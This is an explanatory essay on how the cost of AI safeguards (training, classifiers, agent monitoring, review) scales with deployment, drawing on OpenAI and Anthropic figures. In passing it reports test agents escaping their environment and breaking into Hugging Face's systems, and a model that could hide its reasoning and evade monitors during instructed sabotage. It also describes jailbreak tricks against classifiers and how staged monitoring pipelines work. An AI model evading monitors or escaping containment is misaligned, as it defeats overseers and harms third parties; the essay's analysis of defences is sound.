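# How the Cost of AI Safeguards Changes as Deployment Grows

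## What does it mean for safeguards to have returns to scale?

AI safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from an AI system in use. Developers combine several kinds. Safety training teaches the model, for example, to refuse to help build a weapon or to respond with care to a person in distress. Screening classifiers are models that read an exchange, or the main model's internal activity, and score it for signs of harm. When the system acts on a computer as an agent, monitoring software tracks its actions and can interrupt them. Human reviewers look at cases the software doesn't resolve, and account enforcement removes people who misuse the service.

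These measures take money, computing power and staff time, and the use of AI has grown quickly. Economists use the term "returns to scale" to describe how cost changes with size. A factory has increasing returns if it can double its output for less than double the cost. Similarly, a developer that handles twice as many exchanges may need double the safeguard budget, or more or less than double, to stay as safe as before. The answer depends largely on what "as safe as before" means, which reasonable people define differently.

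### Volume, failure rate and total harm

Deployment volume, written N, is the number of uses in a period. The usual unit is the exchange, meaning one message from a user and the system's reply. The failure rate, p, is the share of uses in which harm gets past the safeguards, and h is the average harm per failure, in dollars or injuries or whatever unit suits the case. Total harm is the product of the three:

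H = N × p × h

If a service handles one billion exchanges a month, with a failure rate p of one per million exchanges and an average loss h of $500 per failure, it has 1,000 failures and causes $500,000 of harm a month. At ten billion exchanges, with p and h unchanged, the harm rises to $5 million a month, even though the system is no more dangerous to any single user.

The formula's simplicity can mislead. An average of $500 can hide a very small chance of an enormous loss that has not yet happened and so is not in any records. The value of p may also change as N grows, because a larger service attracts different users and more attackers.

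ChatGPT's growth shows how fast N can rise. At OpenAI's 2025 developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI (2025) also published the second figure on its event page. At the next conference, in September 2026, Altman put the number at 1.2 billion (Engadget, 2026, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*). That is a twelvefold rise in about three years, or a doubling roughly every ten months.

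Something that is rare per user still affects many people when a service is large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That share is 150,000 people out of 100 million weekly users, and 1.8 million out of 1.2 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied it to the 800 million users ChatGPT had in October 2025 and got 1.2 million people a week.

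These calculations assume that the share was the same in 2023 and 2026 as in October 2025, which nobody has shown. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and its users' behavior change. Detection is also hard when cases are this rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other messages would produce about two false alarms for every true case.

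More importantly, 1.8 million is a measure of need. It counts people for whom a bad answer could matter a great deal, many of whom may have received a good one. To estimate failures, one would have to know how often ChatGPT answered badly, and OpenAI's post gives no such rate for ordinary traffic. The post does report that the updated model met OpenAI's criteria 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.8 million would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to provoke bad responses and cautioned that error rates on its tests do not represent average traffic.

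How fast a safeguard's cost grows also depends on the unit it scales with. In a 2026 update, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, up about an eighth from 800 million in October 2025. Over the same period, traffic through its interface for software developers went from 6 billion to more than 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute, about two and a half times as much. The two figures cover different products, but the cost of a safeguard that scales with text on the developer interface would have grown much faster than the cost of one that scales with users on ChatGPT. Agents will probably widen the gap. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on and act without a prompt. A person with such an agent still counts as one weekly user, however many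 actions the agent takes.

### Total, average and marginal cost

Total cost is everything the developer spends on safeguards in a period. Average cost is that total divided by volume. Marginal cost is what one more use adds to the total. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on safety training regardless of volume, plus 0.1 cents per exchange on screening, and that this keeps the failure rate steady. (The prices here and in the examples below are invented.) At one billion exchanges a year, the total is $11 million, the average is 1.1 cents and the marginal cost is 0.1 cents. At 100 billion exchanges, the total is $110 million and the average drops to 0.11 cents, while the marginal cost is still 0.1 cents.

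Cost elasticity is the percentage by which total cost rises when volume rises by one percent. It equals marginal cost divided by average cost. An elasticity below 1 means increasing returns to scale, exactly 1 means constant returns, and above 1 means decreasing returns. In the example, it is about 0.09 at one billion exchanges and about 0.91 at 100 billion. The developer has increasing returns at every volume, but they are close to constant once the service is large, because training is then a small share of total cost. An elasticity estimated on a small service is therefore a poor predictor of the elasticity of a large one.

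### Diminishing returns to spending

Decreasing returns to scale are easy to confuse with diminishing returns to spending because safety gets more expensive in both cases, but either can hold without the other. Diminishing returns to spending means that, for a service at a fixed volume, each further dollar prevents less harm than the one before.

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day. Spending $1,000 a day on screening leaves 40 failures a day, $2,000 leaves 20, and $4,000 leaves 10. The second thousand dollars prevents 20 failures, but the next two thousand prevent only 10 more, so returns to spending diminish. Now suppose the service grows to two million exchanges a day and the developer wants to keep the failure rate at 20 per million. If the money pays for a closer reading of each exchange, the cost doubles with volume, from $2,000 to $4,000 a day, which is constant returns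 to scale. If the money instead pays for training that protects every exchange, $2,000 is still enough, and returns to scale are increasing.

Conversely, a safeguard can have decreasing returns to scale even when returns to spending do not diminish. Suppose every $10 of a reviewer's time stops one harmful exchange, no matter how many have already been stopped. A service with one million exchanges a day attracts 100 attempts at misuse. To hold failures to 20 per million exchanges, reviewers must stop 80 of them, which costs $800. The service then doubles in volume, becomes better known, and attracts 300 attempts. At the same failure rate, 40 may get through, so reviewers must stop 260, which costs $2,600. Cost has more than tripled while volume has only doubled, because attempts at misuse grew faster than the service did.

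### Four standards for "as safe as before"

All these examples hold the failure rate constant. This reflects one possible aim, the constant-rate standard, which requires that harm per use not rise but allows total harm to grow in proportion to use. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot has good reason to apply this standard, since their own risk does not depend on how many other people use it. A regulator comparing products of different sizes might also prefer rates, as might a developer comparing one release with the next. OpenAI presented its 2025 improvements this way, as reductions of 65% to 80% in the frequency of responses that fell short of its criteria. Substitution provides another argument for the standard. If people bring the chatbot problems they would otherwise have taken somewhere worse, total harm from the chatbot can rise while harm in the world falls.

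Under the constant-total standard, total harm should not rise as volume grows, so the failure rate must halve each time volume doubles. This will appeal to people who bear the harm without having chosen the product. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used a chatbot, and is no better off because the fraud was one exchange in ten million rather than one in a million. Public services have a similar reason to count totals, because a hospital or a crisis line can take only a certain number of people, whatever share of ChatGPT's users they represent.

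The difference is large at the growth rates above. If the need per user and the harm per failure stayed the same, a 65% cut in the failure rate would offset growth by a factor of about 2.9. With the rise from 800 million to 1.2 billion users, that cut would bring total harm down to about half its earlier level. Total harm would still be more than four times as high after the twelvefold rise since 2023, and holding it level would take a cut of about 92%.

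Under the constant-total standard, somebody must decide whose total counts. If each developer has its own ceiling, total harm can double when a second developer of the same size enters the market. If all developers share one ceiling, a newcomer can get an allowance only if the others give up some of theirs. The constant-rate standard avoids this problem, but both standards preserve the initial level of harm, which may have been too high or needlessly low.

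For harms that nobody could reverse, such as an engineered pandemic, an average over many failures is not of much use. Someone worried mainly about these might aim for a constant probability of any catastrophe at all. If each use carries an independent chance p of catastrophe, the probability of at least one in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p while that product is small. With a chance of one in a trillion per exchange, a billion exchanges a year carry a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, 100 billion carry about 9.5%, and a trillion carry about 63%. Keeping the probability at 0.1% therefore requires the failure rate to fall almost exactly in step with volume, as under the constant-total standard. Even then the risk accumulates over time, since 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

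The assumption that each use carries an independent risk is doubtful, because copies of one model share their flaws. If catastrophe could come only from a single hidden flaw, and there is a 1% chance that the model has it, then more use cannot raise the probability of catastrophe above 1%. In that case, most of the risk comes early, once there are enough uses for somebody to come across the flaw, and the useful spending is on finding it before release.

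An economist might object that all three aims ignore how much the uses are worth, and propose that harm should stay in proportion to benefit. If every use is worth the same, this is equivalent to the constant-rate standard. But people may well adopt a tool for its most valuable purposes first. If volume then rises twelvefold and benefit only sixfold, harm can rise at most sixfold, so the failure rate has to halve. If instead the newer uses are worth more than the old ones, as when an agent completes a week of work, a higher rate of harm per use would be acceptable. The usual reply is that the people who benefit and the people who are harmed can be different people, and a good ratio of total benefit to total harm doesn't help those who are harmed.

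Whether a given set of costs shows returns to scale can depend on which of these standards we use. For example, a service might double from 100 million to 200 million exchanges a year.

| Situation | Failures per million | Failures a year | Safeguard cost a year | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth (100 million exchanges) | 10 | 1,000 | $10 million | 10 cents |
| After growth, constant rate | 10 | 2,000 | $12 million | 6 cents |
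| After growth, harm in proportion to benefit (benefit up by half) | 7.5 | 1,500 | $18 million | 9 cents |
| After growth, constant total | 5 | 1,000 | $30 million | 15 cents |

When volume doubles, the developer's safeguard costs rise by a fifth under the constant-rate standard, which means increasing returns to scale. Under the constant-total standard, its costs triple with the same technology and prices, which means decreasing returns. People can therefore disagree about whether safety gets cheaper or more expensive with size and both be right, because they are applying different standards. More accurate cost figures would not resolve the disagreement.

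The gap between those two rows comes from diminishing returns to spending. A developer that only has to keep its failure rate constant can stay at the same point on the curve relating spending to failures as the service grows, but one that has to keep total harm constant must move to a more expensive point each time use doubles. The size of that increase depends on how steep the curve is and how much of the spending can be shared across uses.

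### Cost that falls with size and cost that falls with time

Safeguards can also become cheaper because the technology improves, and a growing company's cost figures tend to combine this effect with the effect of volume. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safeguards for one billion exchanges and, two years later, $20 million for four billion, at the same failure rate. Cost has doubled while volume has quadrupled, which looks like increasing returns with an elasticity of 0.5. But if better chips and smaller classifiers halved the price of screening for everyone in those two years, the later bill would have been $40 million at the old prices. Cost would then have quadrupled along with volume, so returns to scale were constant and the whole saving came from better technology.

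Savings from size are available only to developers that grow, which gives large developers an advantage over small ones. Savings from progress also reach small developers and those that delay expansion by a year, but they can fail to keep pace with growth. With volume doubling every ten months and each exchange needing its own screening, the cost of screening an exchange would have to halve every ten months to keep the total cost level at a constant failure rate.

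In practice, returns to scale are hard to separate from progress over time, partly because volume can cause progress. A large service comes across more strange cases, its developers can train on them, and its revenue pays for the work. For example, the 65% reduction that OpenAI reported in October 2025 was relative to a version of the model released in mid-August, little more than two months earlier. The company attributed the improvement to retraining with the help of more than 170 clinicians, which looks like progress over time. But one company's history can't show whether a service a tenth of the size would have found the same problems or paid for the same experts. Much better evidence on returns to scale would come from comparing, at the same date, developers of different sizes that use similar technology and aim at the same failure rate.

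## Which safeguard costs are paid once, and which recur with use?

The developer in the earlier examples had two safeguard costs, a fixed sum for safety training and a small charge for screening each exchange. Real budgets also include other costs. Developers pay with each new model for safety training, evaluations, classifiers, and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model before release to find its weak points. They pay for screening and monitoring at every use. When a detector flags a use, they may also have to investigate it and later answer the user's appeal. Incidents add repair costs, and laws add the costs of audits and reports.

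Some spending belongs in more than one of these groups. A classifier costs money to build and again each time it runs. An incident can also create lasting costs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, checked workloads one at a time before restarting them, and stopped some training for two weeks. Those were one-time costs, but OpenAI also began to require stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code, and it will keep paying for that as long as the rule stands. The incident arose in the company's own testing, so costs of this kind need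 not depend on deployment volume.

### The crowding exponent

How each of these costs responds to growth depends on whether uses have to share the protection it buys. Training that teaches a model to refuse to help build a bomb protects the billionth exchange as well as the first. An hour that a reviewer spends on one case, by contrast, is not available for any other. The crowding exponent, γ, measures where a safeguard lies between these extremes. If a developer spends S on a safeguard in a period with N uses, the effective spending behind each use is

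E = S / N^γ

Each use benefits from the whole budget when γ = 0, but only from its own share, S/N, when γ = 1. If the failure rate depends on E, keeping that rate constant requires keeping E constant, so S has to grow in proportion to N^γ. Doubling the volume then requires no extra money at γ = 0, 41% more at γ = 0.5 and 100% more at γ = 1. For a single safeguard under the constant-rate standard, γ therefore equals the cost elasticity.

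Intermediate values of γ are plausible for work that deals with patterns rather than single cases. For example, when engineers block a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), they block it for everyone who copies it, so their workload depends on the number of distinct jailbreaks rather than the number of attempts. If a hundredfold rise in traffic brought ten times as many distinct jailbreaks, γ would be 0.5.

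| Type of cost | Examples | What drives it | Crowding exponent at a steady failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per model | Safety training, red-teaming, evaluations, building classifiers | Number of releases | 0 during the model's life |
| Per use | Screening, monitoring | Exchanges, tokens or agent actions | 1 |
| Per flag | Investigations, appeals | Flagged uses | 1 if the flagged share stays the same |
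| Per incident | Response, repair | Failures that need action | 1 if incidents come from customers' use |
| Per legal duty | Audits, reports | Laws, and the models they cover | Close to 0 |

The entries for flags and incidents are less certain than the others. A developer can change how much it flags by adjusting its detectors, and one investigation may settle many related flags. The developer can also leave part of the work to its customers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, which covers an October 2026 post, reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers' agents does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the system supports pausing, the monitoring pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

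False alarms also take up customers' time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, warned that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that comes through the developer interface stops. If the share of work flagged stays the same, this burden doubles when use doubles, but the AI developer's own accounts would show little of it.

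### A per-model cost is fixed only until the next release

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $20 million on safety training and testing before releasing a model, then $0.10 per thousand exchanges on screening. If the model handles one billion exchanges over its lifetime, the upfront cost comes to $20 per thousand exchanges, for a total of $20.10. At one trillion exchanges, the upfront cost falls to $0.02 per thousand and the total to $0.12. The developer then spends $120 million overall, five-sixths of it on screening. Upfront and screening costs are equal at 200 billion exchanges. The developer saves most by making training and testing cheaper if volume is well below that level, and by making screening cheaper if it is well above.

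A one-time safeguard cost is spread over the exchanges a model serves before its successor replaces it. For a service that handles one trillion exchanges a year, safeguards cost $0.12 per thousand exchanges with one model a year, $0.18 with four, and $0.34 with a new model every month. If release frequency grew as fast as use, the $20 million for each model would always be spread over the same number of exchanges, and a cost with γ = 0 for each model would grow in proportion to volume over the years.

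Successor models come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by November the blogger thezvi was reviewing the next version's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. So the company could not assume that a property it had paid for in one model would carry over fully to the next.

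OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much testing each model needs, but not what it costs. The company tested Astra on difficult conversations, on separate standards for users under 18, and on jailbreaks written by other models. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misbehavior, and worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, on further attacks. Some of this work carries over between models. The automated attacker that OpenAI used to train Astra extended an approach from an earlier model, and the company retests each new model against jailbreaks from previous rounds. That collection grows with every round, so the retesting probably grows with each release. However, OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them. One model's safeguards can also serve several products. OpenAI's dots agents run on Astra, and the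 company covered them in an appendix to the same card.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before its public release, and acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. With slower releases, each model's fixed costs are spread over more uses. But the developer also loses whatever the delayed model would have earned, which could easily exceed the savings.

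### What monitoring costs per use

Developers have published very little about what safeguards cost per use. The most informative figure is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as distinct from the calculations that adjust it during training. OpenAI monitored evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) wherever the model had tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. From 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it also monitored all other use of Astra with tools.

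Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Checking in stages costs less than having an expensive model read everything.

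OpenAI cautioned that the cost varies a good deal between workloads. Its later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) suggests one reason. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the most advanced training runs and internal coding work skip the cheap first stage and go directly to an AI reviewer. For other work, the system sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first stage has passed. So even if no agent ever misbehaved, the amount of costlier review would grow with volume.

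The 20% figure, which is easy to misread, is a percentage of only the inference that OpenAI monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* likened it to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. The Spanish technology site Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly explained that OpenAI was not devoting a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to the task. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitored inference uses. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the company's compute. Even on a cluster running only monitored inference, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total, or 20 units for every 100 units of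 work.

In August, this cost depended mainly on how much research OpenAI did, not on how many people used its products. That changed with Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring of all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure. By November, according to OpenAI, monitoring covered frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings. A company spokesperson had said in August that customers would not bear the cost, but The Next Web reported that remark as being about internal research.

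Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the 20% ratio also holds for customers' agents, because the external system differs from the internal one, partly to protect customers' privacy. If it did, monitoring would have a crowding exponent of 1, with volume measured in compute rather than users. If inference then became cheaper and the ratio stayed the same, monitoring would become cheaper too.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gave an older figure that looks similar. It reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning, in which a model reads a written policy and judges content against it, had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The two percentages have different bases, and 16% of a total that includes the safety work equals about 19% on top of everything else. The two figures may describe much the same amount of safety compute if "total compute" meant the compute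 used to run the launched product. That is the most likely reading, but OpenAI did not specify it. However, 16% was the top of a range, while 20% was a general estimate.

The older figure also concerned new products. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, new models often launch with stricter policies and more compute for applying them, and OpenAI adjusts the policies as it learns from real use. If the compute comes down as well, part of the apparent per-use cost is a launch cost, and figures from launch periods overstate what a mature service spends on safeguards.

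Developers also have some choice between paying in advance and paying per use. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples could still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that reasoning can take a lot of time and compute. Suppose a trained classifier costs $480,000 to build and $0.02 per thousand exchanges to run, while the reasoning model costs nothing to build and $0.50 per thousand to run. The trained classifier becomes cheaper after one billion exchanges, a total that a large service reaches quickly but a small one may never reach.

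Frequent policy changes alter this calculation, because each one may require new labels and retraining. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that updating a rule takes hours with the reasoning approach, compared with weeks otherwise. With a new policy every quarter, the classifier in the example would need a billion exchanges a quarter to pay for itself. Still, a growing service can often replace a recurring cost with an upfront one, so its total cost may rise more slowly than its early costs suggest.

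### Safety's share of research compute

Anthropic, another large AI developer, estimated in an analysis of 17 September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). This figure mainly concerns the shared side of the budget. Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12% in the same week. The two shares may overlap, since an AI system can do safety research.

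Research that makes a model safer protects every later use of it, so most of this spending probably has a crowding exponent near 0. The estimate covers only research and development, so it excludes the compute for screening customers' exchanges. It also excludes salaries, human reviewers and revenue lost to delays. It spans only eight days, so one large experiment could have moved the result.

A share is also a poor guide to an amount. If research compute tripled while safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, the compute for safety would double. Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% don't show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety. Anthropic divided safety research by all research, while OpenAI divided monitoring by the work it monitored, so one company could report both figures.

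Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety work as a way to influence the pace of AI development. Under such a rule, safety spending would grow with research spending, regardless of the number of users. That could provide more than enough for a company whose research grew faster than its deployment, but too little for one whose deployment grew faster, particularly if its main risks came from how people used the product.

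### Once-and-done problems and ongoing problems

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes costs that end from costs that continue in a different way. Once someone solves what he calls a once-and-done problem, applying the solution costs very little compared with the technology as a whole. His examples include error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals, and fire-resistant building materials. In an ongoing problem such as computer security, each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it, so defenders have to keep investing. He thinks problems often combine the two, with a large initial effort followed by a smaller continuing one.

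Cotton-Barratt distinguishes once-and-done problems from ongoing ones by how much safety investment a technology needs as it becomes more powerful. The requirement levels off for a once-and-done problem and keeps rising for an ongoing one. This is separate from whether the cost recurs with each use. Error-correcting codes are a solved problem in his sense, yet they add extra bits to every message. One round of red-teaming a new model serves any number of users, but a more capable model may need a longer round. Cotton-Barratt's measure of investment combines the cost of research with the cost of applying the results, and he acknowledges that his curves depend on how much of each takes place.

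Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it, appears close to solved in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the share of indirect attacks withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an eighteenfold drop in successful attacks. Because the improvement came from training, it adds little to the cost of each use. However, the attacks came from OpenAI's own automated system, and human attackers may find ones that it missed.

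Monitoring looks more like an ongoing cost. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, so this ability may not lead to more harm in practice. But if later models' reasoning is harder to interpret, each monitored use may need closer, more expensive review, which would raise the total cost of monitoring even if usage stayed constant.

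### Do fixed costs favor large developers?

At the invented prices above, a developer whose model serves one billion exchanges pays nearly 170 times as much per exchange for safeguards as one serving a trillion. If both charged $5 per thousand exchanges, the large developer would spend about 2% of its revenue on safeguards, while the small developer's entire revenue would not cover them. The small developer would have to raise more capital, charge more, or do less testing. This difference in cost per exchange is the main reason to expect fixed safety costs to concentrate the market.

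Many small companies avoid paying up front for safety training and testing by building on a large developer's model. The price of each use includes a small share of those costs. Other companies can use shared tools. Maginative described ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed so that smaller platforms don't each have to build their own moderation software, policy templates and test data. Developers can also run OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models under their own rules. These arrangements reduce the fixed cost of building a safeguard, but a small platform still has to pay for the computing power to run it and for someone to deal with what it flags.

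Fixed costs also depend on what a model can do. OpenAI needed its strictest isolation because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. A company with a much weaker model can reasonably skip most of that isolation. A small developer with a very capable model has a harder problem, because it needs the same tests as OpenAI but has far fewer customers to pay for them.

Legal duties raise the same issue, and lawmakers can respond by exempting small companies, as Illinois's SB 315 does with a revenue threshold. A hypothetical audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. An exemption removes that burden and makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before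 it has earned much, and it would be exempt while its safeguards were least tested. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover that laboratory, but it would require evaluating small developers' models to determine which were exempt.

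## How much does it cost to screen every exchange?

Screening uses compute on every exchange, so its efficiency matters most on a large service. Anthropic has published compute figures for several successive designs of a safeguard that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The latest design uses 3.5% of the compute of a system built to the original design. Larger services can expect further savings if growth caused this reduction, but they can't count on growth to bring them if better engineering was the cause.

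### Separate classifiers for the request and the reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first design. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked, and school chemistry and cleaning products as allowed. A language model then writes example requests and replies of both kinds, and software translates them, rephrases them and disguises them with known jailbreaks. The developers then train two classifiers, both small language models, on the results.

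The input classifier reads the whole request and gives its verdict as a single token before the user sees any answer. The output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

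The cost of screening comes from running extra models over the same text. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated that screening added 23.7% to the cost of inference. They based this estimate on Anthropic's public prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges rather than on measured compute. If Anthropic's profit margin differed between the two models, the actual increase in compute would differ from 23.7%.

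An average exchange in that sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so reading the input accounted for about 97% of the screening cost. If users attached documents twice as long, screening the same number of exchanges would cost nearly twice as much.

The system refused more than 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It also refused more ordinary users. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own chat service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That figure is for chemical weapons alone. With a constitution for all CBRN weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which the team had tuned for robustness, refused about 44%.

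### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get around separate classifiers for prompts and replies. An attacker might scatter a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model replace the names of chemicals with names of food flavorings. A classifier that receives only the reply lacks the context to interpret the substitute words.

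Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, a single model that reads the request and then reads the reply in batches, with the request still in view. It stores its calculations on the request so it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as they did with separate classifiers. But screening cost about 50% more, because the exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model for both the request and the reply, while the system Anthropic compared it with used a Haiku-sized model for the request and a smaller one for the reply.

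### The cost of a cascade

Anthropic's next design checked exchanges in stages, as OpenAI's agent monitoring does. In such a cascade, a cheap first stage reads everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a costlier second stage. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, e is the share of exchanges it escalates, and c₂ is the cost of the second stage.

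In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second-stage model and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If we set the second-stage model's cost, c₂, to 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% as much as running the second-stage model on every exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

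Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because an alarm leads to a closer look, not a refusal. Missed attacks are a bigger problem because they never reach the second stage. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. Anthropic had also switched to a newer second-stage model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the surrounding software more efficient. According to the paper, the updated second stage alone reduced compute threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the paper's figures. By either calculation,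 the newer model and software contributed at least as much as the cascade.

### Probes that reuse the main model's work

The first stage was now the largest expense. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the main model has already made. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results:

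z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a high score z suggests harm. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

Training a probe to classify a reply before it is complete takes care because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those paragraphs wherever they appeared. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe gave the highest scores for harm.

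A probe takes far less computation than a separate classifier. In the paper's example, which uses Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The cheaper probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The final decision on those exchanges uses both scores.

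With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

### What the series measures

The four systems compare as follows. The last column applies each refusal rate to a billion exchanges.

| System | What reads the exchange | Relative compute | Refusals in production | Refusals per billion exchanges |
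|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730,000 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 0.038% | 380,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then a larger one for about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360,000 |
| Production system | Probe, then probe and classifier together for 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500,000 |

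The baseline of 100 is the cost of Anthropic's rebuild of its earlier system, with separate input and output classifiers, not the cost of running the guarded model. The 3.5 therefore does not mean that screening adds 3.5% to the price of an exchange. If the rebuilt system added about 24% to inference, as the 2025 system did, the production system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the rebuild used a smaller output classifier and guarded a different model. Still, it is far below the 20% that OpenAI reported for monitoring agents across whole tasks for many kinds of misbehavior.

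Refusals fell much less than compute did. Compared with Anthropic's own rebuild, they fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and they were lower still in the two intermediate systems. The systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things, so the rise from 0.036% to 0.050% may have little to do with the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older one was an increase over an unguarded model, and it counted conversations, each of which can contain several requests, so the apparent drop of almost nine-tenths is misleading.

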